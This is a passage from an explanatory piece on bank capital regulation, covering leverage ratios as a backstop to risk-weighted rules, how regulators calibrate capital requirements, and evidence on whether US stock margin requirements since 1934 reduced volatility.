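The study simulates this. If every bank with a leverage ratio below 3% moves up to 3% and its risk measure rises by 2 points, the estimated probability of distress falls by 86% on average. If the banks instead take as much risk as the risk-weighted rule allows, it falls by 48%, a result significant only at the 10% level. When banks with ratios between 3% and 4% move up to 4% and take the maximum risk, the estimated fall is about 5% and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

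So European banks probably did take a bit more risk, and the extra capital probably more than made up for it. But the ratio was not yet binding during these years, so the study has to assume that banks were already preparing for it. The study also measures risk by the official risk weights, so it would miss a bank that moved into riskier assets with the same weight.

Britain offers a more direct test, because its leverage requirement took effect in 2016 and at first covered only banking groups with at least £50 billion of retail deposits. Fatouh and colleagues compare the eight covered groups with similar banks that were not covered, using data from 2014 to 2020. They find no increase in asset risk and a slight fall in leverage. The cost of insuring the covered banks' debt against default also fell relative to the other banks, which suggests that investors thought they had become safer. Fatouh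 and colleagues think that risky assets may have paid too little in those years of low interest rates to make switching to them worthwhile. If so, banks might respond differently when rates are higher. Eight banks are also too few to rule out a modest effect.

### Improving the ratio without becoming safer

A bank can improve its risk-weighted ratio by lowering its risk weights without reducing its risk. The first Basel Accord had only five weights, each covering many different assets, so a bank could choose the riskiest and highest-yielding assets within a category. Critics also complained that risk was moving into low-weight categories, according to a 2013 speech published by the Bank for International Settlements. Regulators responded by letting banks calculate weights with their own models, first for trading risks in 1996 and then for loans under Basel II in 2004.

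This gave banks a new way to reduce the requirement. Suppose the loan bank from the first example uses a model that cuts the average weight on its loans from 100% to 50%. The capital it needs for 100 of loans falls from 8 to 4, and its maximum leverage doubles from 12.5 to 25, although the borrowers are no more likely to repay. Some reduction was intentional, since Basel II rewarded better risk management with lower requirements. But Esho and colleagues report that much of the gap between the banks' own weights and the standard ones does not reflect differences in risk. The average weights of the largest banks fell steadily after risk weighting began, which made the banks look safer while their leverage rose sharply in the years before the crisis.

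A bank can game a plain ratio in a different way, called window dressing, by shrinking its balance sheet on the day it reports. Suppose that for almost the whole quarter a bank has capital of 4 and exposures of 160, including 40 of overnight repo loans. Its ratio is 2.5%. On the last day of the quarter, it doesn't renew the repo loans and uses the cash to repay its own short-term debts. Its exposures fall to 120, and it reports a ratio of 3.3%. The next day it borrows and lends the 40 again. A bank can't do this with five-year business loans, so it will usually cut short-term lending to other financial firms, which then have to find cash elsewhere on the same day.

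Averaging over the quarter mostly removes the advantage. If the bank in the example had to average its exposure over 90 days, the one day of lower exposure would reduce the average only from 160 to about 159.6. The older American leverage requirement uses average assets as its denominator. A regulator can also ask for figures for dates the bank doesn't know in advance. Haldane and Madouros say American regulators began doing this in 1869, and the name "call report", which American banks still use for their regulatory returns, comes from that practice.

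Both measures also miss some exposure when a bank or fund obtains it through a contract that the formula undercounts, such as a total return swap.

### What it means for the leverage ratio to be a backstop

Regulators keep both ratios because each has different weaknesses. The risk-weighted rule discourages a bank from filling its balance sheet with risky loans, and the leverage ratio limits the damage if the risk weights are wrong. When the leverage ratio serves as a backstop, it normally requires less capital than the risk-weighted rule, so it binds only when a bank's risk weights are unusually low.

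For example, if the loan bank faces an 8% risk-weighted rule and a 3% leverage ratio, it gains from cutting its average risk weight only until the weight reaches 37.5%. Further cuts don't reduce the capital it needs, because the leverage ratio still requires 3 of capital for every 100 of assets. This backstop caps the bank's leverage at about 33, even though it doesn't prevent the bank from manipulating its weights.

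Smith compares the leverage ratio to a national speed limit, which applies on every road while the authorities set lower limits on dangerous ones. Most people accept the need for both kinds of speed limit, but people disagree more about which rule should usually bind for banks.

Haldane and Madouros think that if one ratio has to bind first for the largest and most complex banks, it should be the leverage ratio, because it predicted their failures better. They would also accept giving the two ratios more equal standing, which would make it harder for banks to exploit either one. The BSA, the trade body for British building societies, takes the opposite view in its *Leverage Ratio Review Interim Report* and wants the leverage ratio to be only a cross-check. Its members mainly make home loans, which tend to have low risk weights, so a strict leverage ratio would be particularly costly for them.

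The Federal Reserve's staff also prefer to use the leverage ratio as a backstop. Aiken and colleagues argue that when the ratio binds, banks become less willing to do safe business with thin margins, such as buying and selling US government bonds for customers. If such business earns 0.1 a year on 100 of assets and requires 3 of capital, the return on that capital is only about 3%. The enhanced supplementary leverage ratio (eSLR) had often become the binding rule for the largest American banks, and regulators lowered it in 2025 partly for this reason. Aiken and colleagues acknowledge that a backstop lets banks take on more leverage through assets whose risk weights are too low, such as certain bonds that have a weight of zero but may not be entirely free of risk.

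### What a good measure needs

The experience with both ratios suggests four tests for any measure that a regulator might use as a limit.

The measure should be observable, so that an outsider can check it without relying on the firm's judgement. Total assets come from audited accounts, although even these depend on the bank admitting that a loan has gone bad. Risk weights from a bank's model are much harder to check. In a 2012 Barclays survey cited by Haldane and Madouros, more than half of investors said they did not understand or trust risk weights.

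The measure should also be hard to manipulate, so that a firm can't improve the number without reducing the danger. Regulators can't judge this from past data alone, because a measure that nobody has yet tried to manipulate will look more reliable than it is.

A limit should measure something related to the harm it is meant to prevent. The number of branches a bank has is easy to observe and hard to fake, but capping it would do little to prevent a collapse. Measures more closely related to the harm are often harder to observe. Risk weights, for example, are meant to better reflect the losses a bank might suffer, but they rely on estimates that outsiders can't easily verify.

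Finally, the measure should be comparable across firms. Accounting standards for derivatives and repo differ between countries, so the Basel Committee had to write its own definitions before one leverage ratio could apply everywhere. Risk weights are harder to standardise when each bank uses its own model. In 2009, Britain's Financial Services Authority gave banks the same hypothetical portfolio and asked how much capital each would hold against it. Any differences in the answers to such a question can't come from the loans, so a regulator who compares banks' risk-weighted ratios is partly comparing their models.

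## Setting a bank leverage cap when the danger point is uncertain

A regulator who has chosen capital divided by total exposure as the measure must still decide what minimum to require. Ideally, the minimum would be based on the leverage at which a banking system becomes dangerous, but nobody knows what that level is. In the fire-sale sketch, the second price fall was as large as the first at a leverage of 51. If each sale lowers the price by twice as much, this happens at a leverage of 26. The true figure depends on how many buyers turn up in a panic, which a regulator can only guess beforehand.

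### The 3% minimum began as a test

In 2010 the Basel Committee decided to test a minimum leverage ratio of 3%. According to BBVA Research (2016), part of the Spanish bank BBVA, the rules had banks disclose their ratios from 2015. The Committee planned to make the minimum binding only in 2018.

The Committee's reasons for starting at 3% are less clear than its plan for testing that number. The limit does not seem very ambitious, since it allows leverage of about 33, roughly the median that Acosta Smith and colleagues reported for the largest European banks at the start of the crisis. The new rule was tougher than this comparison suggests, because it used a stricter definition of capital and a broader measure of exposures than banks' accounts had. Still, a limit close to the typical large bank's leverage just before the crisis needs some justification.

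In *Calibrating the leverage ratio* (2015), Fender and Lewrick of the Bank for International Settlements used a framework and historical bank data to assess how high the minimum leverage ratio should be. They considered the ratio's cyclical and structural effects and whether it fitted with the risk-weighted rules. With several caveats, they found considerable room to raise the requirement to about 4–5%, or a maximum leverage of 20 to 25. The Committee kept 3% for most banks, and only its later buffer for GSIBs takes some banks into that range.

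### Deriving the number from the risk-weighted rules

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee (FPC), which oversees the stability of the whole financial system, based its leverage buffers on existing risk-weighted buffers, setting each at 35% of its risk-weighted counterpart. If a bank must hold extra capital equal to 2% of its risk-weighted assets because of its size, its leverage requirement therefore rises by 0.7% of its total exposure.

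The 35% is close to 3% divided by 8.5%, where 8.5% is the Basel minimum for Tier 1 capital plus the standard buffer above it. At an average risk weight of 35%, the leverage buffers and the risk-weighted buffers are equally strict. Scaling them in proportion keeps the two rules equally strict at roughly the same average risk weight as before, so the leverage ratio stays a backstop when the FPC tightens the risk-weighted rule.

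The FPC's experience also shows how such a link can go wrong. In 2019 it decided to raise the normal level of the countercyclical buffer, which regulators build up in good times and release in bad ones, from 1% to 2% of risk-weighted assets. It offset the increase by lowering other risk-weighted requirements but did not lower leverage requirements to match. According to the Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2026), leverage requirements therefore rose unintentionally when the higher rate took effect. For a bank that lends only in Britain, they rose by 35% of the 1-point increase, or 0.35 percentage points. On exposures of £500 billion, that is £1.75 billion of extra capital.

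The British minimum now in force is 3.25%, measured without the reserves that banks keep at the central bank. For a bank with a systemic buffer of 2% and only British customers, the full requirement is

3.25% + (35% × 2%) + (35% × 2%) = 4.65%

where the last term is the countercyclical part. That allows a leverage of about 21.5. In July 2026 the FPC proposed to drop the countercyclical part, raise the systemic part to the international 50%, and split the 3.25% into a minimum of 3% and a general buffer of 0.25%. The same bank would then need 4.25%, for a leverage of about 23.5. Across large banks the reduction would average about 0.2 points once the FPC also counts the capital they need to pass its stress test. Some FPC members worried that the change might encourage more leverage in financial markets, as the Cyprus Mail's *Bank of England announces plan to relax bank capital requirements*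 (2026) reports, and in late November the cut was still only a proposal.

Tying the leverage requirement to the risk-weighted requirement sets how strict the two are relative to each other. If the risk-weighted requirement is too low, the leverage requirement will be too low as well, so someone still has to estimate how much capital is enough.

### How much capital past crises would have used up

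One way to set a cap when the danger point is uncertain is to look at past losses. *Benefits and Costs of Bank Capital*, an International Monetary Fund (IMF) discussion note by Dagher, Dell'Ariccia and colleagues (2016), examines how much capital banks would have needed in earlier crises to avoid both losses for their creditors and government rescues.

*A New Look at Bank Capital* (2016), on the Oxford Law Blogs, starts with the share of loans that borrowers stopped repaying in each crisis. Banks usually recover something on such loans, so it multiplies this share by the fraction that a bank typically loses, about 50% in American data. Suppose a bank holds nothing but loans and 20% of them go bad. It loses 10% of its assets, so it needs a leverage ratio of at least 10% to survive. If its risk weights average 50%, that equity equals 20% of its risk-weighted assets. The true requirement could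 be lower, because past provisions and current profits would absorb some of the loss first, or higher, because a bank can't carry on with exactly zero equity.

Each crisis gives one such number. In slides on the study, Dell'Ariccia and colleagues conclude that capital of 15–23% of risk-weighted assets would have been enough in most past crises in advanced economies, and that more capital would have brought only marginal benefits. The remaining crises were so severe that a few more percentage points of capital would not have covered the losses.

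The method is appealing largely because it needs no theory of why crises happen. But the historical losses depended on what governments and banks did at the time. Governments often stepped in while losses were still growing, so the losses might have been larger without a rescue. Better-capitalised banks might also have sold fewer assets in a panic and lost less. These errors work in opposite directions, and nobody knows which is bigger. The choice to cover a majority of crises instead of nine out of ten is also a judgement about how much safety is worth paying for, which data on losses can't settle.

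### Weighing rarer crises against dearer credit

A cost-benefit calculation tries to estimate what that safety is worth. Later calculations followed the approach of the Basel Committee's *An assessment of the long-term economic impact* (2010). More capital makes crises less likely, and each crisis avoided prevents a loss of output. But more capital may also lead banks to charge more for loans, so that firms invest less and output is permanently lower. Regulators should keep raising capital requirements until the next percentage point would reduce output by more than it saves.

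Three inputs are enough for a simple version.

- Crisis probability. According to *The Costs and Benefits of Bank Capital*, a review of this literature, the Committee's calibration puts the yearly probability of a crisis at 4.6% when banks hold capital of 7%, and at 0.3% when they hold 15%, with each added point helping less than the one before. A curve that drops by 29% with every point fits both ends.
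- The cost of a crisis. If output ends up 3% lower for ever, and a loss next year counts 5% less than the same loss today, the total is 3%/5%, or 60% of one year's GDP.
- The cost of capital. Each point lowers yearly output by 0.09%, the median effect in the models that regulators used in 2010.

Going from 7% to 8% cuts the yearly probability of a crisis from 4.6% to about 3.3%. This saves 1.33% × 60%, or 0.80% of GDP a year, and costs 0.09%. Going from 13% to 14% still saves 0.10%, but going from 14% to 15% saves only 0.07%, which is less than it costs, so the best whole number is 14%.

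The table shows the best capital ratio, as a percentage of risk-weighted assets, under different assumptions. A crisis might cut output by 5% for four years and leave no lasting damage, for a total loss of 20% of GDP. Or it might cut output by 8% permanently, a loss of 160% of GDP at the same discount rate. Capital might also do less to prevent crises than the Committee thought.

| Fall in crisis probability per point of capital | Crisis costs 20% of GDP | Crisis costs 60% | Crisis costs 160% |
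|---|---|---|---|
| 29% | 11% | 14% | 17% |
| 15% | 10% | 17% | 23% |
| 5% | 7% or less | 16% | 35% |

With the Committee's curve, making a crisis eight times as costly raises the answer by only 6 points, because after the first few points there are few crises left to prevent. If capital is less effective, the answer depends much more on the cost of a crisis. Weaker protection can justify either more capital or less. When each point prevents only 5% of the remaining crises, a cheap crisis isn't worth preventing this way at all, while a very expensive one justifies going on to 35%. (That last number assumes that costs and benefits keep behaving the same way far outside the range that anyone has measured, so it deserves very little trust.)

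The historical evidence also casts doubt on the middle input, but for a different reason. Jordà and colleagues found that capital did little to prevent crises but that countries with better-capitalised banks recovered faster. In the formula, the benefit of capital would then come from making crises less costly rather than less likely. If the probability of a crisis stayed at 4.6% a year and more capital halved the damage from 60% to 30% of GDP, the saving would be 4.6% × 30%, or about 1.4% of GDP a year. The case for more capital can therefore survive this finding, but regulators can't simply reuse the optimal capital level from a calibration that relies on capital preventing crises.

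### Why published estimates disagree

Published estimates vary about as widely as the table suggests. In *An Empirical Economic Assessment of the Costs and Benefits of Bank Capital*, Firestone, Lorenc and Ranish (2017) put the best capital ratio for the United States between just over 13% and 26%. They attribute this wide range to researchers' freedom in choosing important inputs, such as the output lost in a crisis. In *Optimal capital ratios for banks in the euro area*, Soederhuizen, Kramer and colleagues (2021) estimate 15–30%, with lower ratios for countries with more stable economies and banks that can raise money easily.

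The best capital requirement also depends on how a model handles loan losses. A loan can never earn more than its interest but can lose most of its value, and many borrowers may default at the same time. Standard models miss much of this, and *Twin Defaults and Bank Capital Requirements* finds that including it raises the best requirement by 5 percentage points.

A disagreement about bail-in accounts for some of the lower estimates. Since the crisis, large banks have had to issue debt that regulators can write off or turn into equity when the bank fails. The Financial Services Forum, which represents the largest American banks, argues in *A Holistic Look at Large Bank Capital* that, counting this debt, its members are already at the high end of a range published by Bank of England researchers. The Bank of England's own benchmark for the whole banking system, set by its Financial Policy Committee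 (FPC), was 14% for a decade, below most other estimates and far below many. *The FPC's assessment of bank capital requirements* explains this largely by the FPC's confidence in the post-crisis reforms, including the ability to wind up a failing bank in an orderly way. In December 2025 the FPC lowered the benchmark to 13%.

That confidence could be misplaced. Some respondents to the FPC pointed out that governments had intervened extensively outside the formal procedures in recent bank failures abroad. If officials lose their nerve again and protect the creditors, the bail-in debt won't absorb the losses and the lower benchmark will prove too low. Defenders of the benchmark reply that the procedures are now fully in place and much more credible than they used to be, but nobody can settle this without the failure of a very large bank.

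### What extra capital does to the price of a loan

Banks' most common objection is that borrowers will pay for the extra capital. The Financial Services Forum argues that equity costs banks more than deposits, that banks pass the difference on to borrowers, and that firms then invest less.

As a rough calculation, suppose a bank pays 10% a year for equity and 3% for debt. If it has to raise its leverage ratio by 1 percentage point, it replaces 1 of debt with 1 of equity for every 100 of assets, which costs an extra 0.07 a year. If the bank passes all of this on to borrowers, loan rates rise by 0.07 percentage points, or 7 basis points. Raising the risk-weighted capital ratio by 1 percentage point costs half as much at an average risk weight of 50%, because it requires only 0.5 of new equity. Shareholders of a safer bank should also accept a lower return, as Modigliani and Miller argued,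 which would reduce both costs.

Published estimates are of roughly this size, including those that the banks cite. In *Fixing What Ain't Broken*, the Financial Services Forum lists researchers' estimates of how much lending rates would rise if required capital rose by 1 percentage point. They include 4 basis points from Kashyap, Stein and Hanson, 6 from the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 7 from Firestone and colleagues, and 9 from the Basel Committee's 2010 assessment. On a $300,000 mortgage, 9 basis points is $270 a year. The Forum calculates from these estimates that the American economy would lose $19–42 billion a year, which is around a tenth of a percent of GDP.

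The costs do add up for larger increases. If each point costs 4 to 9 basis points, going from 13% to 23.5% adds roughly 40 to 95, and anyone with a mortgage would notice the upper figure. *Higher Bank Capital Requirements Would Come at a Price*, a Brookings Institution article, makes this point against people who think banks could fund themselves with far more equity at almost no cost to the economy. In its view, the costs of going that far would exceed the benefits, but it mainly calls for both sides to debate the trade-off.

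Lower requirements may not lead to more lending. The planned British cuts to the leverage and risk-weighted requirements would free enough capital to support about £175 billion of loans, according to The Standard's *Bank of England to cut capital requirements for UK-focused lenders*. But the Bank of England found no evidence that banks had been holding back loans to protect their capital. Banks were earning well and paying out money through dividends and share buybacks, and some respondents expected them to pay out the freed capital too. Others cited studies in which better-capitalised banks lend more because their funding is cheaper.

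Banks also warn that strict rules will push lending from banks to other lenders. This has happened to some extent in Britain, where companies now borrow more from funds and bond markets. The FPC doesn't see all of this shift as harmful. A fund whose investors can't withdraw their money at short notice is better suited to holding some risky loans than a bank that has promised to repay its depositors in full. But banks increasingly lend to these funds, so some of the risk returns to them.

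### Setting the cap high on purpose

If the best ratio is so uncertain, it may be better to ask which error would do less harm. In the main example above, where the best ratio is 14%, choosing 10% instead loses 0.38% of GDP a year, while choosing 18% loses 0.17%. The gap grows with larger errors, to a loss of 1.9% at a ratio of 7% against 0.4% at 21%.

The regulator might also be wrong about the whole model. Suppose she requires 14%, but crises cost little and capital does little to prevent them, as in the bottom left corner of the table. She then wastes about 0.35% of GDP a year compared with requiring 7%. If she requires 7% and the main example is right, she loses over five times as much. She should choose the higher requirement unless she is fairly sure that the bottom left corner is right.

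Admati and Hellwig take this reasoning a long way, and want banks to have equity of 20–30% of total assets, which means leverage of between 3 and 5. If they are right that equity seems expensive to banks mainly because debt is subsidised, then requiring too much equity does little harm, so regulators can set the cap far below the danger point without estimating that point precisely.

The Minneapolis Plan, which the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis published in final form in 2017, combines this reasoning with a cost-benefit calculation. It would require banks with more than $250 billion of assets to hold common equity of 23.5% of risk-weighted assets, which it equates to a leverage ratio of 15%. If the Treasury still considered a bank too important to fail after five years, that bank's requirement would rise each year, up to 38%, or a leverage ratio of 24%. At that point the bank would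 either be very hard to bankrupt or have a strong reason to break itself up. The plan would also tax the borrowing of large non-bank lenders, to make risk less likely to move to them.

The argument is weakest at such high capital levels, which no modern economy has tried. The calculation assumes that the tenth extra percentage point of capital costs the same as the first. If much lending moved to funds with hidden leverage of their own, the cost of too strict a cap could rise steeply and the asymmetry might disappear. The high capital ratios of the late 19th century don't settle the question, because there were crises then too and banking has changed a great deal since.

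The next table lists the recommendations. Figures marked "own" are leverage ratios that the study or plan itself gives. The others are rough estimates that assume an average risk weight of 50%. At 35%, the British crossing point, they would be about a third lower. Definitions of capital also differ somewhat. The table includes *Optimal bank capital* (Miles, Yang and Marcheggiano, 2011), an early British cost-benefit study that separates the costs to an individual bank from the costs to society.

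| Source | Method | Capital, % of risk-weighted assets | Leverage ratio | Highest leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fender and Lewrick | Historical bank data | – | 4–5% (own) | 20–25 |
| Bank of England benchmark | Cost-benefit, with judgement | 13% | 6.5% | 15 |
| Firestone and colleagues | Cost-benefit | 13–26% | 6.5–13% | 8–15 |
| Dagher and colleagues | Past losses | 15–23% | 7.5–11.5% | 9–13 |
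| Soederhuizen and colleagues | Cost-benefit | 15–30% | 7.5–15% | 7–13 |
| Miles and colleagues | Cost-benefit | 16–20% | 8–10% | 10–13 |
| Minneapolis Plan, first step | Cost-benefit and asymmetric harm | 23.5% | 15% (own) | 7 |
| Minneapolis Plan, last step | Asymmetric harm | 38% | 24% (own) | 4 |
| Admati and Hellwig | Asymmetric harm | – | 20–30% (own) | 3–5 |

Every leverage ratio in the table is above the international minimum of 3%, so the estimates all imply that 3% would be too low on its own. The minimum is only a backstop to other capital requirements, so this doesn't necessarily mean that the rules as a whole are too weak. The estimates also vary widely, with the highest about seven times the lowest.

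### Rules that allow for a wrong number

Regulators can also design the limit so that an error in the number does less damage, most simply by adding a margin for what they know they measure badly. The Bank of England's 13% benchmark adds 2 percentage points to an estimated optimum of 11% to cover gaps in the measurement of risk-weighted assets, according to NCB Capital Markets' *Bank of England Eases Bank Capital Requirements in Bid to Boost Growth* (2025).

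A buffer above the minimum, like the one for GSIBs, also lets restrictions tighten gradually as a bank approaches the level at which the regulator is confident that something is wrong. With only a 4% minimum, a bank at 4.1% is free to pay dividends and a bank at 3.9% is in breach, although nobody believes that the danger begins at exactly 4%.

The British proposal to split 3.25% into a 3% minimum and a 0.25% general buffer follows this logic. The total stays the same, but the FPC could cut the buffer to zero in a crisis or raise it above 0.25% if risks built up, without changing the minimum.

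Banks are sometimes reluctant to use their buffers as regulators intend. They worry that investors will see it as a sign of weakness, and they hold common equity worth about 2% of risk-weighted assets on top of all their requirements, as the Bank of England reports. Some of this extra equity is ordinary prudence, but it makes the effective limit tighter than the official one. A regulator who ignores it will misjudge the cost of setting the limit at a given level.

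Phasing in a limit reduces the harm if the limit turns out to be hard to meet. Take a bank with assets of 100 and equity of 3 that must reach a ratio of 4%. If it has to comply at once and can't raise new equity, it must shrink its assets to 75, either by selling a quarter of them or by refusing to renew loans. If it has two years and retains earnings of 0.5 a year, it can raise its equity to 4 without selling anything. For this reason, the Financial Stability Board (2010) and the Basel Committee expected that giving banks time would almost certainly soften the effect on lending.

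Giving banks more time to adjust seems to bring little benefit beyond the first few years. *Benefits of increased capital and liquidity requirements for banks outweigh costs* (Langton, 2010) reports that, in the two bodies' modelling, GDP falls slightly more when banks have only two years to adjust, but allowing more than four years makes little difference. In every scenario, GDP later returns to its earlier path. A long transition also carries a risk, because banks will still be at their old leverage if a crisis arrives in the meantime.

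Regulators can also collect banks' leverage figures before enforcing a limit, as the Basel Committee did with its 3% test. They learn how many banks would fall short and which definitions cause trouble, and investors can put pressure on the weakest banks. European supervisors considered excessive leverage in their reviews of individual banks from 2013, well before a common minimum applied. But the Basel trial wasn't clean, because some of the European banks that Acosta Smith and colleagues studied were adjusting to the 3% limit while the Committee was still testing it.

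## Checking whether a limit works: US stock margin requirements since 1934

The Basel Committee could learn from its trial which banks would miss a 3% minimum, but not whether the minimum would prevent any harm. A limit's effects are easier to study when a regulator has raised and lowered it many times. The Federal Reserve changed the margin requirement for American stocks 22 times between 1934 and 1974, but economists still disagree about what the changes achieved.

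### What Congress wanted

In the 1920s, loans to stock buyers often exceeded 10% of the market value of the stocks listed on the New York Stock Exchange, and some estimates reach 20% or more (Peter Fortune, *Is Margin Lending Marginal?*, Boston Fed, late 2001). Many people blamed the loans for the depth of the 1929 crash, and the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 gave the Federal Reserve the power to limit them.

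*Margin Requirements, Volatility, and Market Integrity* (Kupiec 1997), a review by a Federal Reserve economist, identifies three apparent aims Congress had for margin requirements. Congress wanted less borrowing to buy stocks, because it believed credit was a fixed pool and each loan to a speculator left less for new factories. It also wanted to protect investors from borrowing too much. Congressman Sam Rayburn, who introduced the bill in the House, worried about the small investor who would be "one of the sheared lambs when he wakes up the next morning." Finally, Congress wanted steadier stock prices.

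The hope for calmer prices came from a theory of "pyramiding". When stocks rise, investors who bought with borrowed money have more equity, so they can borrow and buy more, which pushes prices up further. When stocks fall, the same investors have to sell, as in a loss spiral.

Regulation T limits only the loan at the time of purchase, but a higher initial margin also delays a margin call, because the investor starts with less debt. The table shows this for an investor who holds $10,000 of stock, has borrowed as much as the rule allows, and must keep a maintenance margin of 25%.

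| Initial margin | Highest leverage | Extra stock she can buy after a 10% rise | Price fall that brings a margin call |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2.5 | $1,500 | 20% |
| 50% | 2 | $1,000 | 33% |
| 75% | 1.33 | $333 | 67% |
| 100% | 1 | None | Never |

If pyramiding matters, a higher requirement should weaken both the boom and the crash. According to *Margin Rules and Margin Trading* (Chen, He and Wei, 2024), the Federal Reserve raised the requirement to curb borrowing in financial markets and lowered it when businesses needed more credit. At one point in the 1940s it reached 100%, which ruled out borrowing from a broker to buy stocks. The requirement has stayed at 50% since 1974, even during the technology bubble of the late 1990s and the GameStop trading frenzy of 2021, when several brokers raised their own requirements.

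### Do higher margins calm the market?

Until the late 1980s, almost all published research found that changes in the margin requirement had no measurable effect on volatility, meaning how widely stock returns vary. The crash of October 1987 revived interest in the question, and a 1988 study by Hardouvelis found that they did have an effect.

Hardouvelis studied monthly returns on the S&P 500 from 1934 to 1987 and found that volatility was lower when margin requirements were higher, which he took to be cause and effect. By his estimate, raising the requirement by 10 percentage points reduces volatility by 8% in the following month and by more in the long run. If monthly returns typically varied by 5%, they would then vary by 4.6%. For small stocks, he estimated a long-run reduction of about 15%.

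Kupiec reports that Ferris and Chance (1988), Schwert (1989), Salinger (1989) and Hsieh and Miller (1990) reexamined the data, applying different statistical techniques to the returns of the whole market, as he had done in 1989. None of them found that higher margins went with lower volatility. They did find that higher margins reduced the amount investors borrowed from their brokers, and that volatility tended to rise before margins did.

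Hsieh and Miller also worked out why Hardouvelis got a different result. He had measured volatility over the previous 12 months and updated the figure every month, so each figure shared 11 months of data with the next, and one volatile month would raise 12 consecutive figures. His margin variable was a 12-month average too. More than 50 years of data gave him over 600 monthly figures, but only about 50 of them didn't overlap, and two slow-moving series can easily appear related by chance. Once Hsieh and Miller allowed for the overlap, the relationship was no longer statistically significant.

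They also objected to the version of his analysis that added a control for the amount of margin lending. If higher margins calm the market, they should do so by reducing this lending, so holding the lending fixed removes the effect he was looking for. It is like testing whether a diet lowers blood pressure through weight loss by comparing only people of the same weight.

In 1990 Hardouvelis confirmed his result with a new measure of volatility. Hsieh and Miller examined that measure too and considered it unsuitable because it produced too many extreme values.

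In his review, Kupiec found no undisputed evidence that margin requirements can control volatility. He took part in the dispute, but his account of the overlapping data does not depend on which side he took. Defenders of margin policy reply that the Federal Reserve changed the requirement too rarely, and that stock prices are too noisy, for these tests to detect an effect. This is a reasonable objection to the claim that the effect is exactly zero, but it gives a regulator little reason to rely on the effect.

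Chen and colleagues list later papers by Hardouvelis, written with Peristiani in 1992 and with Theodossiou in 2002, as supporting the view that margin rules reduce volatility. Fortune's Boston Fed article describes the results as mixed and adds that even a real effect might be too small to matter. The effect might also appear only in the short run or in normal periods, and be small during a boom or a crash, when Congress had most wanted it.

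In a joint report after the 1987 crash, the heads of four American agencies also disagreed about whether margins affected volatility. David Ruder of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the stock markets, thought higher margins on stock futures would calm stock prices. The Federal Reserve's Alan Greenspan and the other two did not think the evidence supported him, and they worried that higher margins would make it harder to trade.

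### When the regulator reacts to the market

All the studies of market-wide volatility face the same difficulty. The Federal Reserve changed margins in response to the market rather than at random, so a study can overstate or understate their effect on volatility.

Suppose the Federal Reserve raises margin requirements after the market has become turbulent. High margins will then coincide with high volatility, which may hide any calming effect the increase had. If the turbulence was going to pass anyway, the increase will instead seem to have worked.

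Or suppose the Federal Reserve raises margin requirements when stocks are booming and it is worried about speculation, the reason it gave most often. Stock prices usually vary less in rising markets than in falling ones, as Fortune points out, so high margin requirements will coincide with low volatility even if they have no effect.

A successful margin policy could produce no visible change in volatility. If speculation was about to raise monthly volatility from 4% to 5%, and a well-timed margin increase kept it at 4%, the data would show that margins rose and volatility stayed the same. A researcher who looked only for a correlation would conclude that margins had no effect.

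Researchers need a way to separate the effect of margin requirements from the reasons for changing them, such as a comparison with stocks or periods that the rule affected differently. More years of the same data would not separate the two.

### Stocks with and without margin loans

The rules on eligible collateral provide one such comparison. For a long time, brokers could lend against only some of the stocks that traded over the counter, outside the exchanges. When the Federal Reserve added a stock to its list of eligible ones, investors could start borrowing from a broker to buy it, while the rules for the rest of the market stayed the same.

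If borrowing makes prices unstable, as the theory of pyramiding holds, the newly eligible stocks should have become more volatile. Seguin (1990) found that their volatility instead fell slightly, by about 2% on average, while their prices rose by about 2% and trading volume by about 30%. The new loans may not be the only cause of these changes, because buyers may also have seen a place on the list as an endorsement by the Federal Reserve. Grube, Joy and Howe (1987) suggested this explanation for a similar rise in prices.

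Seguin and Jarrell (1993) studied the crash of October 1987, when pyramiding should have been easiest to see. Margin lending was at a record high, and the crash led to many margin calls. Trading volume rose 14–40% more in stocks eligible for margin loans than in ineligible ones, and Seguin and Jarrell found evidence that forced sales were part of the reason. But the eligible stocks fell slightly less, with returns 0.8% higher. Apparently, some investors had to sell, and others bought from them without demanding an especially low price.

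This is probably the most direct evidence against pyramiding in the stock market, but it has two weaknesses. First, stocks that are hard to trade are less likely to be eligible for margin loans, and they might have fallen further in a panic simply because they were hard to trade. Second, an investor who gets a margin call can sell anything she owns, including stocks she bought without a loan. If many investors did so, the forced sales lowered the prices of both eligible and ineligible stocks, and a comparison between the two groups would not show that damage.

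Stock-index futures offer another test. A futures margin has to cover only about one day's possible loss, so it allows much more leverage than a 50% requirement. If leverage makes stock prices volatile, the start of futures trading should have raised volatility about as much as a large cut in the stock margin would.

Harris (1989) compared stocks in the S&P 500 with similar stocks outside it, year by year from 1975 to 1987. The two groups were about equally volatile before index futures existed. Afterwards, daily volatility was 0.03 to 0.14 percentage points higher for the S&P 500 stocks, compared with average daily volatility of about 2%. Edwards (1988) found that the markets underlying four kinds of financial futures were mostly less volatile after futures trading began, except for stocks in 1987.

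These studies suggest that a large increase in leverage had little effect on ordinary volatility. But futures also make it easier to bet on a fall in prices, which could restrain a bubble and offset some of the effect of the leverage. Theorists disagree about whether higher margin requirements make prices more stable. In a model by Kupiec and Sharpe (1991), a high requirement can make prices less stable because, after a fall, it prevents the investors most willing to take risks from borrowing to buy.

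### What tighter margins did change

The margin requirement seems to have little effect on volatility, so it may never have restricted anyone. *Margin Requirements and the Security Market Line* (Jylhä, 2018) tests this by comparing the prices of risky stocks across the Federal Reserve's 22 changes to the requirement.

The test uses a stock's beta, which measures how strongly it moves with the market. A stock with a beta of 2 tends to rise 2% when the market rises 1%, and to fall 2% when the market falls 1%. An investor who wants twice the market's risk can borrow as much money as she already has and put the total into an index fund. If she can't borrow, she can get a similar exposure by putting all her own money into stocks with a beta of 2. When many investors do this, they bid up the prices of high-beta stocks, which lowers those stocks' later returns.

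Tighter margins should therefore shrink the extra return on high-beta stocks, and Jylhä found that they did. The limit was strict enough to change how investors priced risk. If the explanation is right, though, some investors made up for borrowing less by buying riskier stocks. Banks have the same incentive when a plain leverage ratio binds, since they can still choose riskier loans.

Akbas, Ay and Koch (2024), in *Initial Margin Requirements and Market Efficiency*, studied how tighter margin requirements affect how quickly stock prices reflect news. They collected 79,062 company earnings announcements from 1934 to 1975, most of them by hand from the Wall Street Journal. Stock prices typically react at once to an earnings surprise but then keep drifting in the same direction for months. A large drift means the first reaction was too small.

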